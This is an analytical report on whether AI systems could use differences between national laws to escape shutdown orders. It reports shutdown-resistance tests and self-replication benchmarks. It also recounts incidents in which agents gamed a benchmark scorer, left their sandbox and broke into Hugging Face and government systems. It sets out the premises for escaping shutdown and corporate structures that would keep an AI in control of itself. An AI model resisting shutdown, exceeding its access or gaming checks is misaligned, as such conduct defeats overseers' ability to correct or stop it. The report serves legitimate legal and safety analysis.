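# Jurisdictional arbitrage by AI systems seeking legal protection from shutdown

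## What shutting down an AI system means, and whose law applies

Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing where to live, register or operate so as to come under the most favorable law. People do it to pay less tax, and companies do it when they choose where to incorporate. For an AI system, it would mean using differences between national laws to keep the system running after a government, a court or its owner has ordered it shut down. The system might seek that protection itself, or a person, company or state might seek it on the system's behalf. The scenario as a whole is hypothetical, but an American agency has ordered companies to destroy AI models, and anyone with access to a model's files can send them abroad over an ordinary internet connection.

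Here, the ordering state is the country whose authorities want the system stopped. The host state is the country where the system, a copy of it, or the company running it is located.

### The parts a law can reach

An order to shut down an AI system could target several things. One is the weights, the numbers learned in training that define a model. For a large model, the file that holds them can be enormous, but it can be copied like any other file. Another is a running copy, which is created when someone loads the weights onto chips and starts the program. Thousands of copies can run at once from one set of weights, each with its own stored state, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished task. A third is compute, meaning the specialised chips and the data centres that house them. An order could also target the company that operates the system, the employees who hold the passwords,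 or the money that pays for the electricity.

Courts have long had tools for most of these. They can freeze a bank account, fine a company, jail an employee who defies an order, or send officers to seize servers. They have the least power over the weights, because seizing one copy of a file does not affect the others.

A hypothetical AI company might be incorporated in Delaware, employ engineers in London, rent data centres in Ireland and Japan, keep a backup of the weights in Canada, bank in New York and sell to customers in Brazil. This arrangement is ordinary, but it gives six governments some power over the system and none of them power over all of it. The parts also differ in how easily they move. A data centre takes years to build and stays where it is. A running copy of the system has to be where its chips are, but a new copy can start wherever there are spare chips. An employee can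 be in only one country at a time, whereas the company can register in a country where it has no employees. The weights can be stored in all these places at once.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) considers which country's rules engineers should build an AI system to follow. The candidates are the places where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, deployer, user or the people it affects are based. Nearly the same list applies to the question of who may shut the system down. International law does not give any one of these states the sole right to order a shutdown, so several could order one at once, and one state could forbid a shutdown that another had ordered.

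### Suspension, withdrawal and deletion

Suspension is a reversible stop. Someone stops the running copies but keeps the weights and the stored state, so the system can later resume where it left off. This requires only control of the machines, or of the people who control them.

Withdrawal of service is a commercial act in which the provider stops offering the system, either to everyone or to customers in one country. The hypothetical company could withdraw from Brazil by closing its Brazilian customers' accounts, and its chips in Ireland and Japan would keep running.

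Deletion means destroying every known copy of the weights, so that nobody can restart the system. The authority that orders it has a much harder task, because someone has to find the copies first. The definition is limited to known copies because nobody can prove that no others exist. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, deletion is almost hopeless once people have started downloading them.

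What counts as escaping an order depends on whether it demands deletion, suspension or withdrawal from a market. A single copy in a foreign country defeats a deletion order, even if it sits idle for years. A copy defeats a suspension order only if it runs, which takes chips, power and someone to pay the bills. An order to withdraw only from the ordering state's market gives little reason to flee, because the system can keep running everywhere else. Suspension is the only one of the three that stops every copy and still allows the decision to be corrected later, which is the basis of the legal case for preferring it to deletion.

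### Powers that exist now

The clearest deletion orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected Facebook users' data. The company had to delete any algorithms or equations derived even partly from that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

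Everalbum, a San Francisco company with a photo-storage app, followed in January 2021. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most of its users without asking, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts even though it had promised to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company ninety days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with its users' biometric information, and required it to confirm the destruction in writing under penalty of perjury.

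The order binds the company and its successors, its officers, agents and employees, and anyone acting in concert with them who has notice of it. It applies wherever the files are stored. A separate clause on getting users' consent to face recognition exempts products offered only outside the United States, but the deletion clause has no such exemption, so the company would have had to delete a copy on a server in Singapore too.

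The Everalbum order let the company keep anything that a "law, regulation, court order, or other legal obligation" required it to keep, without specifying American law. A company might try to exploit this gap by finding a country whose law required it to preserve its model weights. An American court could well decide that only American obligations count, but the wording allows a company to argue otherwise.

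Everalbum is weak evidence of what would happen in a contested case, because the company agreed to the order and gave up its right to challenge it in court. The order also required deletion only because of how the company had obtained its data, not because of how capable or dangerous the models were.

The FTC has since become less inclined to use the remedy. Deletion was common in its privacy settlements under its former chair, Lina Khan, but in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained open. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, note that on the day Meador spoke, the agency published a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company. Clarifai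 deleted the photos anyway and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them, but according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, it remains unknown whether models derived from the photos survive elsewhere.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order barring Rytr, an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that could produce fake product reviews. It cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* reports. According to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*, the agency reasoned that possible misuse does not justify sweeping prohibitions without evidence of fraud or tangible harm to consumers. The agency is therefore unlikely to order a model destroyed because of what it might do. Other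 parts of the US government have other powers, and in June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's models.

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates a model's availability on the market. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures open to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm.

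None of these measures amounts to deletion. *Article 3* defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and recall as getting it back from the businesses and bodies that use it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Both definitions apply to AI systems, and the Act has no separate ones for models. A provider could comply in full and keep its weights. It could also keep serving customers in America, because "making available on the market" refers only to the Union market. A model that a company uses only for research, before any release, falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

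National authorities in the EU have their own power over AI systems that present a risk. Under *Article 79*, an authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does nothing, the authority can act itself within its own national market. Authorities have fewer requirements to enforce for now, because the EU has postponed the main ones for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

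The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical talks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In early December, Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg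 report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. They would be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the power to demand the withdrawal or recall of such a model is still untested.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three powers of a state: making rules about conduct, judging cases about that conduct in its courts, and having its officials carry out the result by force. Borders limit the third power, called enforcement jurisdiction, much more than the other two.

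The classic authority on jurisdiction is the *Lotus* case, which arose from a shipping accident. On the night of 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which broke in two and sank, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the police arrested its officer of the watch, a Frenchman named Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France objected that only French courts could try him. The two governments put the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, and it ruled for Turkey in 1927.

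Under the judgment, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it, which in practice means unless the other state has consented. That rule still holds. The judgment also gives a state wide freedom, within its own territory, to extend its laws and the jurisdiction of its courts to people, property and acts abroad. International lawyers have since narrowed that freedom, and most now expect a recognised link, such as the nationality of the offender or harm on the state's own territory.

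The AI Act illustrates both rules. Article 2, reproduced in ETO's policy archive, applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, whether the provider is established in the Union or in a third country. The *Lotus* judgment leaves room for rules that apply abroad in this way. The Commission can also fine a company in California, but it cannot send officials to a data centre in Texas to switch the machines off. The judgment gives a similar example, in which a warship would break international law by putting an officer aboard a foreign vessel on the high seas, even just to take evidence.

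Turkey could punish Demons because his ship came into a Turkish port. If the *Lotus* had turned back for Marseille, Turkish police could not have arrested him, even though Turkish law would have been the same. Similarly, Everalbum's promise under penalty of perjury had force because the company had its offices in San Francisco, where an American court could easily act against it.

### The argument for escape

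Shipping is also the standard example of arbitrage. A ship on the high seas is subject, with few exceptions, only to the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, as the Permanent Court of International Justice confirmed in the same judgment. Owners in Greece or Germany can therefore register their ships in Panama or Liberia and sail under that country's rules on tax, wages and crew, which is called flying a flag of convenience. A haven is a state or territory that goes further and attracts an activity by refusing to apply or enforce other countries' rules on it.

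The case for thinking that an AI system could escape a shutdown in this way has four premises:

1. Someone wants the system kept running, whether that is the system itself, its owner, its users or a government.
2. Some country's law would protect it.
3. The system can be placed in that country and run there.
4. The ordering state can neither reach the system there nor move the host state to give it up.

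If all four hold, the order fails.

The conclusion follows only if a single country satisfies all of the last three premises. A state with generous laws but no chips can store the weights, which is enough to defeat a deletion, but it cannot run the system. A state with many data centres may not want a dispute with the state that ordered the shutdown over one data centre.

"Protect" can also mean several things. The strongest protection would be a right belonging to the AI system itself. A company's ordinary property rights in the system's weights might have the same effect, and so might a host state's refusal to carry out foreign orders. Such a refusal requires no new law and no position on what an AI system is.

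The *Lotus* rule supports only part of the fourth premise. It bars the ordering state's officers from acting in the host state, but it does not stop the ordering state from arresting an engineer who lands at its airports, freezing money in its own banks or cutting off the supply of chips. A system whose weights are safe abroad may still need the engineer, the money and the chips.

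## Who would seek protection for an AI system, and what has been observed

The argument for escape first assumes that someone would act on the AI system's behalf: the system itself, its owner, people who believe it deserves protection, or a government that wants its services. Companies, campaigners and governments have often resisted foreign orders when it suited them, so it takes little evidence to believe they might do so again. The idea that an AI system might do the same is stranger, and researchers have put most of their effort into testing it.

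### Shutdown tests

In theory, an AI system could resist shutdown without fearing death or being designed to value its own existence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012.

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, ran the best-known test of whether AI models resist shutdown in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) recounts that Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of questions and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Several did so even though their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. The extreme case was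 Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which interfered 97 percent of the time in one version of the test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more often when the prompt warned that they would never run again. This is the best evidence from these tests that survival matters to a model, but it is weak because the warning may have led the models to play a role familiar from science fiction.

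*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, says of such tests that a model's output does nothing until the surrounding program executes it, and that some person or company runs that program. A court order addressed to the operator therefore does not depend on the model's cooperation, as long as the operator still controls the program.

The newest test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates of non-compliance. It inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, then measured how seven recent models responded. The request had six versions, ranging from a plain instruction to stop to a notice that the task had used 95 percent of its budget. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8, 1.4 and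 3.6 percent of the time on three sets of tasks. The highest single result was 11.7 percent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped.

The signature check made a large difference. In an earlier round without it, Fable 5 failed to stop in 23 percent of trials on the third set of tasks, and Qwen failed in 47.5 percent. When Fable 5 could check signatures, it stopped in every trial on those tasks. Some of the more obedient models also obeyed fake requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 that the researchers had planted in files.

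When the models gave reasons for continuing, they mostly wrote that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, responded to the budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues do not list survival among the main reasons, but they classify 8 to 17 percent of the failures as "other". In about half of the failures on one set of tasks, the model gave no reason. A model's stated reason may also differ from what caused its behaviour.

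All six requests concerned a single programming task. None mentioned a court, a government or the deletion of the model's weights, and legal protection in another jurisdiction would not help a model finish repairing a program. The models' tendency to distrust unverified requests may matter more for the law, because an order from a foreign court would come from someone other than the operator, and a model trained to ignore requests from strangers might ignore the order too.

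### Self-copying tests

A system trying to escape without human help would also have to copy itself. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that test the skills this would take: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, installing them on new compute and staying there. The five models tested could rent cloud machines and copy weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to stay on new compute for long. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, though they were improving rapidly.

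UK AISI had seen several of these skills improve by the third quarter of 2025, but only in controlled, simplified environments. RepliBench also tests the skills separately, often with simulated payment processors and cloud providers. A model that failed some of the tasks probably could not replicate by itself, but UK AISI does not claim that passing them all would mean a model could.

Banks and cloud companies ask customers to prove who they are, and an AI system has no passport or company registration. AI systems could pass these checks more easily, without becoming any more capable, if a country let them register companies.

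### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared board, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

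OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists cheating on the test as a primary cause of the incident, along with the agents' refusal to give up on tasks that looked impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

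METR found that the agents mainly sought to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The list of motives does not include survival, but AI agents classified the motives, METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, and survival was not one of the seven questions METR had agreed with OpenAI to investigate.

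Some agents gave up their own runs to help the others. One agent approved a risky experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer, which had concluded that it could no longer pass its own task, went ahead. Another agent was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but apparently decided to keep its promise. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running. The agents could still have had an interest in the model's survival, because each was only one running copy and ending it didn't affect the model's weights.

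None of the sixteen entries in OpenAI's timeline of the incident involves an agent copying the model's weights, and the company describes no agent seeking legal protection or a country to run in. The agents had obtained other people's machines, working credentials and internet access, which are much of what an escaping system would need, but they used them to look for a grading script.

Some of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements, and stories about dangerous models help the company raise money, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). But Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" in a comment that OpenAI published. The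 Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber-intelligence agency, also described the models as working on a benchmark. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own systems had attacked other companies, according to Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026).

### Agents in government systems

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted him as saying that the agent "accessed both public and non–public files", though investigators did not believe it had reached any personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident may have compromised three other government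 systems.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the portal on 19 June. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the agent had "established ongoing access", which an agent looking for refuge would presumably have tried to do.

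OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible Australian agency until 10 September, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. A government cannot order the shutdown of a system it does not know about, and for three months Australia did not know this one had been on its server.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found similar behaviour in the public logs of a web-scanning service. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) describes an agent that tried one workaround after another to get data from Thailand's narcotics control board. Other agents probed American websites for security flaws while looking for a photograph in a university library and for graduation figures. The headline overstates the article, which reports that none of the intrusion attempts Transluce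 identified appears to have worked.

In each of these cases the agents were trying to finish tasks people had given them, which makes the AI system the weakest of the four candidates for now. Though this remains hypothetical, the same persistence could lead an agent to seek legal protection if its task lasted long enough. An agent told to run a business for ten years would have a practical reason to care which country could shut it down, even if it cared nothing for its own existence.

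### Owners and developers

An owner's motive is easier to see, because a leading model costs a great deal to train and a deletion order destroys the whole investment. The company may also want to keep a model that it doesn't intend to sell. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model responsible, which amounts to suspension, and did not mention deleting it. Investigators may want to study such a model, but the choice also shows how reluctant a developer can be to destroy weights even after its model has attacked another company.

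This is still far from moving the weights abroad to defy a regulator. Everalbum agreed to destroy its models, but it had much less to lose by complying than OpenAI or Anthropic would. But a large developer also has offices, staff, customers and bank accounts in the state that issued the order, and leaving to avoid it would put them all at risk.

Owners may also argue that an AI system is legally separate from them to limit their own liability. Air Canada made a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had given a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions,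 called it "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay.

This interest in separation can conflict with ownership. If an AI system were a legal person in the same way as a human, nobody could own it, and its developer would lose the asset the developer was trying to protect. A company avoids this problem because it is a legal person that shareholders can own and control without owing its debts. Owners would therefore benefit much more from a corporate form, such as the one in Delaware's AI company proposal, than from anything like human rights for AI.

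Even then, limited liability would protect the owner's other assets if the system caused harm, but it would not keep the system running, because a court could still order the new company to stop operating. An owner who only wanted to avoid paying damages might be happy to see the system shut down.

### People who believe an AI system deserves protection

Some people want to protect AI systems for the systems' own sake. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded a small group called the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) with a chatbot called Maya. Robert Booth reported in The Guardian in August 2025 that three humans and seven AI systems were running it. The group wants to be ready in case any AI system is conscious, though it does not claim that all of them are. Its aims include protecting conscious systems from "deletion, denial and forced obedience".

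UFAIR shows that some people are motivated to seek protection for AI systems, but it is a fringe organisation. Its AI members add little to the evidence about what AI systems want, because a chatbot can produce a plea for protection after long conversations with a sympathetic user whether or not it wants protection.

Users' ordinary attachment to a model has had more effect. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users found warm and friendly, with GPT-5. Users protested, some of them grieving, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. They succeeded as customers, without claiming that the model had rights. The model had also been withdrawn by its owner, and public pressure would probably have less effect on a regulator that believed the model was dangerous.

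Sympathisers' options could depend on whether they can get the weights. With an open-weight model, they can keep a copy at home. With a closed model, they would need help from an employee or a thief, or legal grounds to compel the owner to preserve it.

The best-known court cases about the legal status of an AI system were brought by its owner, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler. He asked patent offices and courts in several countries to recognise his system DABUS as an inventor, and lost in the United States and the United Kingdom. Thaler wanted the patents for himself. A claim against deletion would instead have to ask for an order keeping the system in existence, and the court would first ask who was bringing it. A subscriber could sue over a broken contract, and a foundation could sue over property it owned, but neither would be asserting a right belonging to the system.

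### A state that wants the system's services

A government could shelter an AI system without believing that the system has any rights. The government might want tax revenue and data-centre jobs, help with military planning, or a capable model that a rival was trying to take off the market. Argentina's offer to AI companies shows that at least one government is willing to compete for the industry, although attracting a business is much easier than protecting one that another country has ordered to shut down.

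Of the four possible protectors, a state can offer the most, since it can refuse to enforce the foreign order and keep foreign officials out. But it has reason to hesitate, because a model dangerous enough for one country to order its deletion may also be dangerous to its host. It might attack the host's own networks, as the OpenAI agent did in Australia, where the government responded with a taskforce and plans for AI safety legislation.

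A state that wanted an AI system's services would probably also want control of its weights. It could then run the system for its own purposes, alter it, or shut it down when a better one became available. The state that ordered the deletion would be unable to enforce it, but another government would have power over the system.

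## Legal personality for AI and its recognition across borders

An AI system could hold rights of its own only if the law treated it as a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties. Human beings are natural persons and have rights for their own sake. For practical reasons, the law also creates juristic persons, such as companies, cities, universities and, in India, Hindu temples.

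Being a juristic person offers little protection against being shut down. A company can own land, sign contracts and go to court, yet its shareholders can sell it, merge it or close it down without anyone thinking they have wronged it. An AI system with the same status might own a data centre and still have no say in whether it kept running. Granting the system rights for its own sake would be a much bigger step.

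Legal status granted in one country can matter in others, as it already does for companies. A Delaware company can buy a flat in Lisbon and sue the tenant there, even though Portugal had no part in creating the company. If AI systems could do the same, one willing country could create a legal person that courts elsewhere would have to deal with.

### How a company's status crosses a border

The US Supreme Court set out the basic American position in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* in 1839. An Alabama man had refused to pay on bills of exchange that banks from other states had bought, arguing that an outside corporation could not make contracts in Alabama. Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed that a corporation "must dwell in the place of its creation", but he ruled for the banks. He held that a corporation could do business in another state with that state's consent, and that courts should presume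 consent unless the state had indicated otherwise.

A state that recognizes a company formed elsewhere also has to decide whose law governs the company's internal affairs, such as who appoints the managers and what the managers owe the owners. American states and England generally apply the law of the place of incorporation. Founders can therefore choose the law by choosing where to incorporate, which is why so many companies with no office in Delaware are incorporated there.

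The rival rule, long associated with Germany, applies the law of the company's "real seat", the place from which its managers run it. A country that follows this rule may refuse to treat a company as validly formed if its founders registered it abroad but run it locally. It is unclear how the rule would apply to a company managed by an AI system, since the system might run in three data centres at once. A court might well look for the human owner instead, in which case moving the software abroad would not change the applicable law.

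In the European Union, the Court of Justice has largely overridden the real seat rule. In *Centros*, a Danish couple registered a company in England, where they needed almost no capital, and applied to open a branch in Denmark. The company had never traded in England. Danish officials refused because the couple were avoiding Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner. In 1999 the court held that the refusal breached the freedom of establishment, and that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse. Three years later, in *Überseering*, it required Germany to let a Dutch company sue in German courts, even though those courts considered that the company had moved its real seat to Germany.

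These judgments could matter a great deal if one EU country made AI systems legal persons. The treaty article on companies also covers "other legal persons governed by public or private law", except non-profit ones, and a commercial AI system with legal personality might qualify. Other member states could then find it hard to refuse to recognize it. The system would still be subject to the AI Act, which applies in every member state.

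Recognition of companies from outside the EU can depend on treaties. German courts still apply the real seat rule to companies from some countries, including Switzerland, but a 1954 treaty commits Germany and the United States to recognise each other's companies. A new kind of Delaware company would therefore have a good argument for recognition in Germany, even if German judges objected to an AI managing it.

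### Would other countries recognise an AI system?

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman suggested in a 2020 article on AI and legal personality that if one state granted personality to an AI system, others would probably recognise it. He based this on an analogy with companies. No state has granted personality to an AI system.

In 1991 the English Court of Appeal recognised a foreign legal person of a kind that English law itself would not create. The case concerned a bronze statue of the god Shiva from a ruined temple in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. A Canadian company, Bumper Development, had bought the statue from a dealer, London police had seized it, and the temple was among those that claimed it. The court allowed the temple to sue because it was a legal person under the law of Tamil Nadu, though not under English law, and the temple won.

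The temple's case was easy in other respects, though. A human representative spoke for the temple, it wanted its own property back, and the judges saw nothing in its claim that offended English public policy. Courts can refuse to apply foreign law that offends their own country's basic policy, so a court might let a foreign AI system sue over an unpaid invoice but refuse to hear its objection to a shutdown that the court's own government had ordered for public safety. Chesterman's suggestion is therefore least reliable when an AI system is trying to avoid being shut down.

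Recognition would also give an AI system only limited protection from shutdown. Every country recognises foreign companies but still fines them, bans their products and orders them to stop doing things. If the state ordering a shutdown recognised the system as a legal person, its regulators could name the system itself in the order. They would normally lack only the power to dissolve that legal person, because that power belongs to the state that created it. The order could still forbid anyone in the ordering state to run the system, even though it would continue to exist as a legal person abroad.

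### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have moved to rule out legal personality for AI, which Americans usually call "personhood". Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI systems personhood, declare that they cannot be conscious, or both. Four of those states have passed such laws, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

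Idaho was the first US state to bar AI from legal personhood. Its governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022 (LegiScan, *ID H0720*, 2022), eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The early bills were mainly a reaction to the movement to give legal rights to rivers and other parts of nature, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, and its sponsor, Cole Christensen, presented it as a way to protect the rights of human beings, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah followed in 2024. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from its statutory definition of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

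The newer bills deal specifically with AI. A Wisconsin bill would have barred AI systems from marrying, and bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin list other prohibitions, such as owning property or holding corporate office. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Some sponsors cite the religious doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. Others worry that companies will blame their AI systems to escape liability, much as Air Canada tried with its chatbot. Many of the bills have nearly identical wording, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found almost no organised opposition to them.

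The laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no rights under American law. As AI Frontiers points out, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in a future case. They also affect Taney's presumption of consent, because a state that has passed such a law has indicated that it does not consent.

State bans on AI personhood differ in how clearly they cover a status granted elsewhere. Under Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), AI systems "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". A lawyer could argue that this leaves Idaho's courts free to recognise a status that another state or country had granted. Utah's law leaves much less room for that argument, because under the text published by the Utah Legislature (2024), a governmental entity may neither grant legal personhood to AI "nor recognize legal personhood in" it. The ban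 binds courts as well as officials, and its definition of legal personhood covers the rights of companies as well as those of individuals. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), a lawsuit by an animal-rights group, challenges the ban as vague and unconstitutional.

None of the four laws settles whether an AI system can run a company. If one did, the company would be the legal person and the AI system would only make its decisions. A Utah judge could accept such a company as a party without recognising the software as a person. The US Constitution also requires each state to honour the final judgments of other states' courts, so a company that won a case in Delaware could probably collect the money in Utah.

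### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that AI systems can gain a form of legal personality without any new law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form. An LLC's owners, called members, can set up its management almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement.

To put an AI system in control of a company, a human first forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The human then writes an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the system decides, transfers money or other property to the company, and resigns. If the company survives the resignation, it is a legal person that nobody owns and the AI system controls. The system is still not a legal person itself, but it can use the company's power to own property, make contracts and sue.

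The last step is the doubtful one, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for ninety days. Bayern argues that in some states this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. If that fails, he suggests setting up two companies that own each other, so that each always has a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has objected that this relies on a strained reading of the statutes and that judges would be unlikely to accept it. No court appears to have ruled on the method.

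Others share Bayern's view that existing law leaves room for this. John Nay, founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, argued with co-authors in *Science* in 2023 that several states have no clear legal bar to an AI agent running a company without human control. But Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told a state commission that an agent probably could not form an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, Government Technology reports. Bayern's method avoids this difficulty by having a human do the paperwork and then leave.

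Since 2017 the Cayman Islands have allowed a "foundation company" to continue without members as long as someone supervises it, and several American states recognise businesses governed by blockchain software. A company without members would have no owner who could order its AI system shut down, but a court could still dissolve the company, and the firm renting it chips could still cut off access.

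### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware is considering a company form designed for AI agents. The state has a financial interest in the idea because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has called a new company form "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent manages without routine human supervision. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity, but the agent would own none of it. Each AIC's sole member would own the whole company. During the trial period, the applicant must be a Delaware entity, so an individual would need to form an ordinary company first.

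The member must put in at least the minimum cash set by the secretary of state, and the AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than that minimum. If the money runs low, the member must add more, and creditors can enforce this duty. In return, the member is generally not liable for the AIC's debts. This protection does not cover a member who uses the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or who lets it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

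AICs would exist only within a regulatory "sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its ordinary rules. The programme would last 30 months, and each company could test for at most 24 months. The whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The secretary of state or a designee would run the programme, with the power to suspend a participant at once and order its AIC dissolved. Reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was about to do something "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents" would be enough. The participant could appeal to a committee chaired by the secretary of state, but could not appeal the committee's decision to a court.

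Section 8012(c) would let the committee make agreements with other states, federal agencies or foreign regulators, under which Delaware's participants could operate abroad and foreign ones could join Delaware's programme. This is the closest the draft comes to cross-border recognition, but it concerns permission to do business and gives the AI agent no legal status anywhere. A government that wanted the agent shut down would also have no reason to sign such an agreement. Another section would let Delaware share a participant's records with foreign regulators, making the company easier for them to supervise.

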